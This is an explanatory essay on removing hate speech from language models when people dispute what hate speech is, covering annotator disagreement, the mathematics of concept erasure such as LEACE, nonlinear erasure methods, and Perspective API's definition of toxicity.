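# Removing hate speech from a language model when people disagree about what it is

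## What is removed, and why the definition of hate speech is disputed

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for belonging to a group, but people disagree about which attacks and which groups count. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text that include hate speech, so they can produce it. Developers have looked for ways to remove it, often together with toxicity, a broader label for rude, abusive or hateful text. Their methods depend on examples that somebody has labelled "hateful" or "not hateful", and people often label the same text differently.

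One Instagram post shows the difficulty. In November 2021 an account devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to demean men with "effeminate mannerisms". According to Meta, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, the author explained in the caption that others had abused them with one of these words, and that the post was an attempt to reclaim the words' power. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use without hostile meaning. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the post as hate speech. The Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). It reasoned that the post fell under an exception in Meta's own policy because its author was discussing and condemning other people's use of the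 slurs. In *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), a bundle of five appeals over similar posts, the Board again overturned removals, including one in Greece and one in the United States.

Suppose a developer announces a model with hate speech removed, and a user asks it to translate the Arabic caption. The model might translate the caption in full, leave out the slurs, or refuse. It might also translate the slurs as ordinary words, without identifying them as hurtful. A developer could call any of these results a success, depending on what "removed" meant and whose reading of the post the developer had adopted.

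### Four things called removal

The earliest developers can act is before training, when they run a classifier, a program that gives each text a score or a label, over the collection and discard whatever scores above some threshold. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 papers in which researchers filtered training text with a single classifier, Google's Perspective. Filtering succeeds if no hate speech is left in the data, but developers can check only that nothing the classifier flags is left, which is a much weaker condition. Even a model trained on data with no hate speech could produce it, because the model can learn what a slur means from dictionaries and court reports, learn from novels how people phrase threats, and combine the two.

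Developers can also leave the data alone and change what the finished model computes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms these through many layers before it picks the next word. The intermediate numbers are its activations, and nobody can read them by eye. To find out whether they carry some piece of information, a researcher collects a few thousand labelled posts, records the activations for each, and trains a probe: a simple classifier that has to predict the label from those numbers alone. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

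score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations for a post, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The probe predicts "hateful" when the score is above zero. If h is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, w is an arrow in that space that points from posts the probe rates harmless toward posts it rates hateful. Researchers call this arrow a direction for hate speech.

Concept erasure takes such information out. In the simplest version, the researcher subtracts from each h its component along w:

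h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

After this, w · h′ is zero for every post, so the probe gives every post the same score, b. A new probe, trained on the changed activations, may well find another arrow that works almost as well. Erasure therefore counts as successful only if no probe of a stated kind, usually linear, can predict the label better than a constant guess. A more flexible classifier might still predict it. A probe's accuracy also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it writes. For a disputed concept, the most important limit is that the researcher computed w from labels supplied by annotators, and other annotators would have produced a different w. If the annotators marked every slur as hateful, reclaimed or not, then w will partly track the presence of slurs.

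Unlearning changes a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one text to the next. Developers train the finished model further, for instance by penalising it for predicting the words of hateful passages and rewarding it for continuing to handle ordinary text well. The strict test is whether the result behaves like a model that was never trained on those passages. A proper comparison requires training a second model from scratch, so developers often check only that the hateful behaviour has gone, and sometimes that a little retraining does not bring it back.

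The last option is to suppress outputs. Developers can train a model to refuse, put a classifier between the model and the user, or use steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction such as w while the model runs. They measure success by counting how many of some thousands of test prompts lead to a hateful answer.

A model can pass this last test and still recognise hate speech well. It has to distinguish a request for a racist joke from a question about the history of racist jokes in order to refuse the first and answer the second. A moderation classifier is the extreme case, since it recognises hate speech but writes nothing. If erasure removed the ability to recognise hate speech, the model could not moderate a forum or explain to a user why a remark gave offence, and it might translate an insult without warning. Anyone who claims to have removed hate speech from a model should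 say which of these changes they made.

### Vague, contested or several things at once

They would still have to say what they mean by hate speech. Some disagreements are only about where to set a threshold, such as how harsh a generalisation about immigrants has to be. A convention can settle these, as it can settle who counts as "tall", because people agree about what they are measuring and differ only over the cut-off. Readers of the Instagram post disagree about what to measure. Someone who objects to the words themselves sees a clear case of hate speech, while someone who looks at what the author was doing sees close to the opposite, so moving the threshold would not resolve their disagreement.

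The philosopher W. B. Gallie described disputes of this sort in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Two people arguing over whether a picture was painted in oils or tempera agree about what oils are, but if they argue over whether it is a work of art, they disagree about the use of the term itself. Gallie held that some arguments of the second kind never end and are still reasonable, with respectable evidence on each side. His example was an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. Everyone accepts that good bowling needs a little of each quality, but they weigh the qualities differently.

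Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and hate speech meets some of them much better than others.

Gallie requires an essentially contested concept to be appraisive, meaning that to apply it is to credit a valued achievement. Read literally, this rules out hate speech, because people who call something hate speech mean to condemn it, as Brown (2017) points out in *What Is Hate Speech?*, a philosophical analysis of the term. The obstacle is probably not serious. Gallie included the condition because people have reason to insist on one weighting of a concept's parts over another only when they are evaluating something, and condemning is a way of evaluating. Later theorists have extended the idea to terms of disapproval.

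The thing in question must also have several parts, which rival descriptions can rank differently. Hate speech fits this condition closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hate Speech* takes four bases for a definition from the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm that the speech causes, the kind of words in it, the ideas it conveys, and its offence against people's dignity. Each basis has problems with some cases. A definition by words misses "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, but catches slurs that their targets have reclaimed, along with the Instagram post. The post isn't hate speech under a definition by ideas, because nobody in it is stirring up hatred, or under one by dignity, because its author is asserting the equal standing that the slurs deny. Under a definition by harm, the answer depends on how the post affects readers, some of whom may find the words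 painful however kindly someone displays them.

Gallie also required a contested concept to be open, meaning that it changes with circumstances in ways nobody can specify in advance. Brown traces the term "hate speech" to a 1988 conference at Hofstra University and to the work of the legal scholar Mari Matsuda. Its core meaning for Matsuda was racist insult, though she already counted anti-gay and anti-lesbian speech as similar, and speakers have since applied the term far more widely. The users of a contested concept must also know that others contest it, and must use it in both attack and defence. Brown gives the example of two Kenyan politicians who were arrested on suspicion of inciting hatred and later acquitted, each of whom claimed innocence and accused the other.

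These conditions define the type. Gallie saw that they would also fit a plain muddle, in which people argue because one word covers two different things, so he added two more to exclude muddles. All users must derive the concept from an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved. Hate speech fits these two conditions least well. Matsuda's article opens with examples that might serve as the exemplar, and Brown and Sinclair (2023), in *Prototypical Examples of Hate Speech*, hold that the ordinary and the legal concept share paradigm cases. But Brown remarks that most people who use the term have never heard of Matsuda, and agreeing that certain cases are hate speech falls short of sharing a tradition. Gallie himself was lenient about this, though, and accepted a loose tradition of revolts and reforms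 as the exemplar for democracy. The parties also dispute whether decades of argument have improved anybody's understanding of hate speech or merely stretched the term.

Brown concludes instead that the term has several meanings, so people are not fighting over the correct definition of one concept. He compares it to Wittgenstein's example of games: chess resembles poker and poker resembles patience, but no single feature is common to all games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Brown's view and also calls the term essentially contested. These positions are hard to reconcile, because Gallie's account of contested concepts requires people to be arguing about the same concept, and Brown thinks they may be arguing about different ones.

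On both Brown's and Gallie's accounts, a developer removing hate speech from a model has no neutral definition to look up, but the accounts differ on what choosing a definition involves. If Brown is right, the developer can name one meaning and remove it, and people who use the term differently can object only that their own meaning was left untouched. If Gallie is right, choosing one meaning is taking a side. Brown's account seems to better describe the term's whole range, from genocide denial to jokes about hair colour. Gallie's better describes disputes over a reclaimed slur, where both parties believe they are talking about the same wrong.

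### From concept to label

Political scientists have long had this problem with democracy, another of Gallie's examples. Adcock and Collier (2002), in *Measurement Validity*, deal with it by separating levels. The top level is the background concept, with all its competing meanings. A researcher chooses one explicit formulation of it, then a procedure for scoring cases by that formulation, and finally gets scores. Whether the scores capture the chosen formulation is a question about measurement, and evidence about the scores cannot settle the separate question of whether the formulation was a good choice. Hartmann and colleagues use the same scheme for toxicity and call the levels concept, construct and measurement instrument.

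In the Instagram case, the construct was Meta's written policy, including its exception for people who discuss or reclaim slurs. The instrument was the review process that applied the policy to posts. The Oversight Board found a fault in the instrument, because Meta's own policy allowed the post. Someone who believes that nobody should publish these words for any purpose objects to the construct. For that person, more accurate review would make the problem worse, because reviewers would leave up more posts like this one.

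In practice, the tools used to detect hate speech also influence how it is defined. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in their survey of machine learning models and datasets for multi-label classification of hate speech, note that definitions usually focus on the speaker's intention, the content, or the effect on the victim. They based their own definition on content and form, largely because a classifier has only the text and often cannot judge intention or effect. That is a sensible engineering reason, but the resulting definition leaves out much of what the dispute over reclaimed slurs is about. They also observe that datasets use different understandings of hate speech, so the same label can mean different things in different datasets.

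Annotators supply the labels, and a dataset's creator has to decide what to ask them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, the creator writes one rule and annotators apply it even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, much as they would in an opinion survey. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most creators had not deliberately chosen either approach, so their datasets record neither a single rule nor an interpretable range of opinion.

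They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 annotators randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
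|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the same proportions. For the descriptive group, the figures imply a Pₑ of about 67%, so the observed agreement of 74% is only about 7 percentage points above chance. In the control group, a short definition produced no more agreement than no definition, and annotators seem to have relied on their own views. Agreement was much higher with detailed guidelines.

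High agreement here means that 20 people could follow the same instructions, not that the instructions describe hate speech correctly. A rule that every slur is hateful, reclaimed or not, would probably produce very high agreement. Prescriptive annotation does offer a written rule that outsiders can read and criticize, but the rule is less useful than it could be because annotators rarely record which guideline led them to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which proposes a way to fix this, cites only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required annotators to keep such a record. Without one, nobody can later tell whether a label follows from the rule or from an annotator's own judgment in a case the rule didn't cover.

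### Why two annotators differ

Two annotators may label the Instagram post differently for a number of reasons. One of them may have labelled the pictures without reading the caption. That is an error by anyone's standard, and the annotator would likely correct it on a second look.

The annotators may instead disagree because they lack context. If they see only the words, without a caption or account name, one might assume the writer is an attacker and the other that the writer is a member of the group. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, stress that it is common for the same words to be abuse, a sign of solidarity or a quotation, depending on who writes them and to whom. More context should resolve this kind of disagreement.

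Two annotators may also disagree after both have read and understood everything, because one thinks that displaying such words does harm whatever the motive, and the other thinks that the people those words target may use them as they like. These annotators have different values, so a second look or more context won't resolve their disagreement.

Berezin and colleagues would go further and include the audience in the definition. They treat toxicity as a property of an event made up of a text, a context and an audience, and it exists where that audience perceives a broken norm and suffers stress as a result. Two audiences could then disagree about a post and both be right. Under this definition, a vicious message in Chinese also rates as low in toxicity when its recipient reads no Chinese. Berezin and colleagues accept this result but add that it does not make the message morally defensible.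 Many people would rather say that the message was hateful but failed to hurt its recipient.

The three sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart after annotation. Röttger and colleagues concede that in descriptive data a disagreement may reflect a real difference of belief or a slip, and that it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Under prescriptive annotation, they treat disagreement as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. This is useful for quality control, but an annotator who rejects the rule has no way to say so.

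Most datasets resolve disagreements among annotators by majority vote, giving each text the label that most of its annotators chose. This is a reasonable way to correct careless errors. When a text is ambiguous, the label reflects the more common guess about its context. When annotators' values differ, the label reflects the view of whichever side had more annotators, so a researcher who trains a probe on those labels and erases the resulting direction from a model erases that side's idea of hate speech. Some researchers instead keep every annotator's answer and train models to predict each one.

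## What a mathematical proof of erasure guarantees when two groups label differently

Of the ways to remove hate speech from a language model, concept erasure comes closest to offering a mathematical proof. A researcher can change the model's activations for a set of labelled posts and then prove that no linear probe can predict the label from them better than a constant guess. The proof covers only the labels the researcher supplied. If two groups of annotators label the posts differently, the researcher can use fairly simple algebra to calculate how much of each group's idea of hate speech remains in the activations.

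### Linear guardedness

The list of activations for one post is x, the activations across a whole collection of posts are X, and the label Z is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for any other. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor w · x + b has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which gives every post the same score. The loss is the penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction. The condition must hold for every convex loss, meaning every loss for which the penalty on an average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. The losses researchers normally use to train probes are convex.

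Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, defined guardedness relative to whatever family of classifiers might try to recover the label. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that for linear predictors it comes down to one condition. The activations linearly guard the label exactly when each of them has zero covariance with it:

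Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X] E[Z] = 0

Here E[ ] means the average over the collection. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If a share p of the posts is hateful, the covariance is also equal to

p(1 − p) × (mean activations of hateful posts − mean activations of other posts)

so the condition is that hateful posts and other posts have the same average activations.

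Some linear predictor beats every constant guess exactly when the hateful posts and the other posts have different mean representations. A linear predictor's average score over each class equals the score it gives to that class's mean. Because the loss is convex, replacing each post's score with its class average cannot raise the total loss. If the two means are equal, this replacement gives every post the same score, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, a linear predictor can improve on the best constant guess by adding a small slope in the direction of the difference between them.

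The guarantee covers only average loss, so it is slightly weaker than it sounds. Suppose half the posts are hateful. On some axis, two-thirds of the hateful posts sit at −1 and the rest at 2, while two-thirds of the other posts sit at 1 and the rest at −2. Both classes average zero, so the axis linearly guards the label, and a probe trained in the usual way gives every post the same score. Yet the rule "hateful if below zero" classifies two-thirds of the posts correctly.

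### The LEACE formula

Many changes to the activations would bring the covariance to zero, including replacing them all with zeros. Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest one, measured by the average squared distance that the activations move. They called the result least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Subtracting E[x] centres the activations on zero. The whitening matrix W then stretches and rotates them until every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Σ_XZ lists the covariances between the activations and the label, and WΣ_XZ is that list after whitening. P projects onto the span of WΣ_XZ, so it keeps only the part of each post's whitened activations that lies along that vector. W⁺ then undoes the whitening. The result is the part of the activations responsible for the covariance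 with the label, and the formula subtracts it from x.

Whitening matters because activations correlate with one another. For a yes-or-no label, write d for the difference between the two class means and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[x])] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

LEACE thus measures how hateful a post looks along one direction, Σ⁻¹d, which accounts for correlations among the activations, and then moves its activations along another, d. The simpler method of subtracting the component along a probe's direction w uses w for both steps. Unless w is parallel to d, some difference between the means remains, and a new probe can find it.

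Researchers used to deal with this by repeating the simple method many times. Belrose and colleagues compared this with LEACE by using each to erase parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT, an older language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of the repeated method removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech after those twenty rounds.

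### Erasing the average of two groups' labels

Nothing in the formula refers to hate speech, so a researcher who supplies different labels Z gets a different eraser, whose guarantee applies to those labels.

Suppose groups A and B have both labelled every post, and write A and B for their labels. A researcher who doesn't want to choose between them might erase the average, Z = (A + B)/2. This is 1 where both groups call a post hateful, 0 where neither does and ½ where they split. (A soft label is an average of the same kind, taken over individual annotators.) When Z is a number like this and not a category, the theorem of Belrose and colleagues covers only squared loss, but that is enough to see what happens. Covariances add, so after erasure

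½ Cov(r(X), A) + ½ Cov(r(X), B) = 0

and therefore

Cov(r(X), A) = −Cov(r(X), B)

After the average label is erased, the two groups' remaining covariances are equal and opposite, so the covariance with their disagreement, A − B, is twice the covariance with A. Any linear information that survives about either group's label is therefore information about where the groups disagree. It can survive because the average gives a split post the value ½ whichever group objected to it, so erasing the average does nothing to make posts that only A objects to look like posts that only B objects to.

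An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The whitened activations have two axes. The first could represent open hostility, which both groups call hateful, and the second the use of reclaimed slurs, which group A calls hateful and group B doesn't. Each group calls half the posts hateful, so each label has variance 0.25, and the groups agree on 75% of posts. The covariances with the two axes are (0.4, 0.2) for A's label and (0.4, −0.2) for B's.

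With whitened activations, the best linear predictor explains a share of a label's variance equal to the sum of the label's squared covariances with the activations, divided by the label's variance. For each group, this share is (0.16 + 0.04) / 0.25, or 80%.

The average label has covariance (0.4, 0), so LEACE deletes the first axis. The remaining covariances are (0, 0.2) for A and (0, −0.2) for B, so a linear predictor can still explain 0.04 / 0.25 = 16% of the variance of each label. The disagreement between A and B also has variance 0.25, but its covariance is (0, 0.4), so a linear predictor explains 64% of its variance both before and after erasure.

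If the researcher erases A's label instead, LEACE removes the direction (0.4, 0.2). B's covariance has a component of (0.24, 0.12) along that direction. Subtracting it leaves (0.16, −0.32), so the remaining activations still explain 51% of the variance in B's label. Erasing both labels requires removing both axes, which in this small example leaves nothing of the activations.

| Label erased | Explained variance left in A's label | Explained variance left in B's label |
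|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Average, equal weights | 16% | 16% |
| Average, A weighted three to one | 4% | 34% |
| A's label only | 0% | 51% |
| Both labels | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows the result if a dataset had three annotators from group A for every one from group B, and annotators within each group agreed. The remaining covariances still point in opposite directions, but B's is three times as long, so its share of explained variance is nine times as large. Averaging in proportion to the number of annotators mostly erases the larger group's idea of hate speech.

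### When disagreement would not matter

The problem in the example arises when the groups are measuring different things, as readers of a reclaimed slur seem to be. If their labels differed only through random mistakes, the disagreement would have no covariance with the activations, and erasing the average label would erase both groups' labels. If the groups judged posts on the same scale but set different thresholds, erasing either label would roughly erase both, because their covariances with the activations would point in about the same direction. The directions would match exactly if the activations were normally distributed and both groups applied a cut-off to the same linear score.

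Existing datasets make it hard to tell which kind of disagreement is more common. HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers also highlighted the words behind their decisions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined the posts where annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, both had highlighted more than half of the words that either had marked. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

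Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that the annotators had different thresholds, and against careless reading. If they are right about thresholds, the geometry is fairly favorable to erasure on those posts. But two people who highlight the same slur may also have understood it differently, and the highlights would look the same in either case. The dataset doesn't include the annotators' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether the disagreements follow group lines. Muhumuza and colleagues also concede that with three annotators per post, they cannot fully separate real differences from noise.

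### Erasing one group's label and keeping the other's

A developer might want to erase A's idea of hate speech while keeping B's, for instance because B's labels match the developer's own policy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when someone erases one label and wants to keep another that is associated with it. The paper is about medical privacy, but the same algebra applies here.

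Suppose the labels of A and B are associated, and the activations carry no linear signal for A's label across the whole collection but still carry one for B's. Then the activations provably carry a linear signal for A's label among the posts that B calls hateful, among the posts that B doesn't, or both. A linear probe trained on the whole collection misses this signal because the association between the labels cancels it out.

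In the invented example, suppose a researcher has erased A's label, and somebody then obtains B's label for each post. B's label alone explains 25% of the variance in A's. The erased activations alone explain none. Together they explain 51%, because the activations make it possible to subtract from B's verdict some of what is peculiar to B. (The match with the 51% in the table is a coincidence.)

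He and colleagues measured the effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted to keep the label for a collapsed lung while erasing the label for a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. After LEACE erased the tube label, the AUROC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, and a purely linear one with 0.606.

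They also offer a variant that removes the covariance with the erased label separately within each value of the label to be kept. It raised the AUROC for a collapsed lung back to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as before, at 0.767. For two groups of annotators, the variant would erase what the activations add about A's verdict once B's is known. By design, it would leave whatever can be inferred about A's verdict from B's, which could be a great deal where people largely agree about hate speech. A probe for A's label over the whole collection would therefore succeed again.

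### Majority votes and more than two groups

Most datasets supply neither an average nor one group's labels, but a majority vote. With three annotators A, B and C, the majority label is

M = AB + AC + BC − 2ABC

which is 1 when at least two of them say "hateful". It contains products of the labels, so setting its covariance with the activations to zero does not make the covariances of A, B and C cancel. The vote also gives the same label to a post that all three annotators condemn and a post that only two condemn. In HateXplain this loses a lot, since the annotators were not unanimous on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

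Erasing a majority vote can therefore leave information that erasing an average would remove. Imagine an activation that is high when one or three annotators call a post hateful and low when none or two do, with all four counts equally common. Its mean is the same on both sides of the vote, so it guards M, but it still has a positive covariance with the number of annotators who call the post hateful. It could covary in the same direction with all three annotators' labels, which means that part of what they agree on has survived too. If the researcher had erased the average of their labels, the three covariances would add up to zero.

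The alternative is to erase every group's label separately. With K groups there are K lists of covariances, and if none of them is a combination of the others, the eraser has to remove K dimensions. (The 18 parts of speech cost BERT only 17 because every word has exactly one of them, so the last covariance follows from the rest. Labels from separate groups have no such constraint.)

Erasing even a handful of a model's several thousand dimensions can do a lot of damage if the model also uses them for other things. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions left the error at 0.69. Grammar is much more central to writing than anybody's label for hate speech, so this is probably near the upper end of the damage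 such an erasure would do.

The researcher also has to estimate each group's covariances from its labelled posts, which is a problem for small groups. When He and colleagues estimated one of their directions in 768 dimensions from about 100 examples, the guarantee held only approximately on new images. A minority group with few annotators would get a less reliable eraser for the same reason.

### What nonlinear classifiers recover

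Linear guardedness doesn't rule out that a more flexible classifier could recover the label. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, four clusters of posts sit at the corners of a square, with hateful posts at two opposite corners and harmless posts at the other two. The classes have the same mean, and no straight line separates them. But a classifier that chooses among four options by comparing four linear scores can identify the corner, and therefore the label. Language models pick their next word by comparing linear scores for every word in their vocabulary, so even a model's last step could in principle recover a label that is linearly guarded in its activations.

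In practice, flexible classifiers can still recover much of the erased information. He and colleagues also ran LEACE on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the images used to compute the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, where the guarantee is not exact, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

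*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tries to close this gap with a method called manifold-aware concept erasure. The method trains a small neural network to predict the label from the activations, then nudges each example's activations in the direction that most weakens the prediction. It repeats the nudge for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight rounds, since removing the easiest clue may expose another. Unrestricted nudges could push activations into regions that no ordinary text produces and damage other information. MANCE therefore finds each example's nearest neighbours among the original activations and allows movement only along the main directions in which those neighbours vary. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences in how widely the two classes spread.

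Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings, 80 of them with images of faces. The other 39 combined 13 language models with three labels: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender and safety. To measure how much information about the label remained, they trained a new neural network on the erased activations and compared its accuracy on unseen examples with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. They also limited how much damage the erasure could do. When they erased gender from short biographies, for example, accuracy in predicting a person's profession could fall only by a set amount.

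With that limit at three percentage points, the new network still beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 points after LEACE and 4.0 points after Obliviator, a nonlinear method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026). After MANCE++, the average margin was 0.0 points, and the network was within half a point of chance in 32 of the 37 language settings where MANCE++ stayed within the limit. A version that could shift activations in any direction left a margin of about 10 points, so the restriction to natural directions seems to account for much of the gain.

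For sycophancy, the closed-form steps that come before MANCE had already brought the network to chance. For safety, they left it 11.5 points above chance, which MANCE++ reduced to 0.2. Safety is the closest of the three labels to hate speech, and its result suggests that a linear eraser alone would leave a good deal of information about hate speech in the model.

These measurements used one kind of network, and Avitan and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the label is unrecoverable. The check on damage is also limited, because it covers only the other labels they chose to test. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used a different method and found that erasing a label thoroughly often meant neutralising a large part of the activation space, along with whatever else was there.

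Under strong assumptions, erasure can be guaranteed against every classifier. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress the activations into a new form and another to rebuild them from that form plus the label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the new form is statistically independent of the label, nobody can recover the label from the new form, which keeps everything else the activations contained. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the label to begin with, which is unlikely for hate speech because it tends to occur with particular topics, groups and turns of phrase. They call this assumption idealised and add that training may not reach the conditions the theorem requires.

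Even perfect erasure would not settle the dispute between A and B. If the activations were fully independent of the groups' average label, a classifier might still be able to distinguish posts that only A condemns from posts that only B condemns, because both have an average label of ½. For erasing a single group's label, He and colleagues prove a matching result. If A's and B's labels are associated, and activations that are fully independent of A's label still carry information about B's, then anyone who knows B's label can learn more about A's from the activations.

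### Directions that predict a label without controlling the output

All these tests use probes, and what a probe can read need not affect what the model writes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the direction that predicts a concept best also steers it best, in three language models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers to questions for one concept, and positive and negative restaurant and shop reviews for the other. For each they built a range of directions,

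(S + λI)⁻¹d

where d is again the difference between the class means, S describes how widely examples vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher sets. When λ is small, the direction avoids activations that vary a lot within a class, which makes for a good probe. As λ grows, the direction turns toward d itself. These are close relatives of the two arrows in LEACE, which measures along one and moves along the other.

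They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on new examples. They then steered the model with each direction and measured how far it shifted toward true answers or positive words. Stronger steering changes the model's predictions more overall, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

The best probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in all three models, while d scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked better along directions closer to d. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along d. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

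For sentiment, the gap in practice was much smaller. The best probe direction steered about as well as d, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better than d. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing matched the texts used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that nobody should reuse a probe's direction for steering without checking how well it steers. They did not test hate speech or toxicity, so the directions for those inside real models need separate experiments.

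Steering along a direction is different from erasing it, so the study does not directly show how erasure changes a model's output. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then used those activations to predict each person's profession. Before erasure, the classifier's success at recognising members of a profession differed between women and men by 0.198, on a measure that combines all professions. Erasure reduced this gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, even though no linear probe could recover gender from them.

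## Perspective API: one company's definition of toxicity as the standard for research

A proof of erasure takes its labels as given, but someone has to supply them. Since 2017, researchers who needed labels for thousands or millions of texts have often used Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on problems such as online harassment and censorship. Perspective gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack.

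Jigsaw built Perspective for website comment sections. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces it to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women who had been targets of Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, which probably explains why its definition of toxicity mentions people leaving. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day.

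Language model developers then found other uses for Perspective. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' outputs and to remove harmful text from training data.

Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

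### One definition for the public, another for the annotators

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. But it told the crowdworkers who labelled its training data to count a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues read this as meaning that either condition was enough.

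Suppose someone on a cooking forum writes, "Your recipe is a bloody mess and I've made it four times this week." The comment is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so it isn't toxic under the public definition. A crowdworker following the instructions could still label it toxic for the rudeness alone. Perspective would learn from such labels, so a researcher who quoted the public definition would describe a narrower category than the one the classifier had learned.

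The word "otherwise" suggests that Jigsaw assumed rude comments drive people away, in which case every rude comment would meet both conditions. The evidence for this assumption is mixed at best. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media.

Both versions of the definition stayed in use. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which Vasserman co-wrote, gives the one with two conditions. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind study, also adopts that one, but its instructions to its own human raters contain the "or".

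At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The crowdworkers did not see the surrounding conversation, so one who read the cooking comment would not have known whether its writer and the cook were friends.

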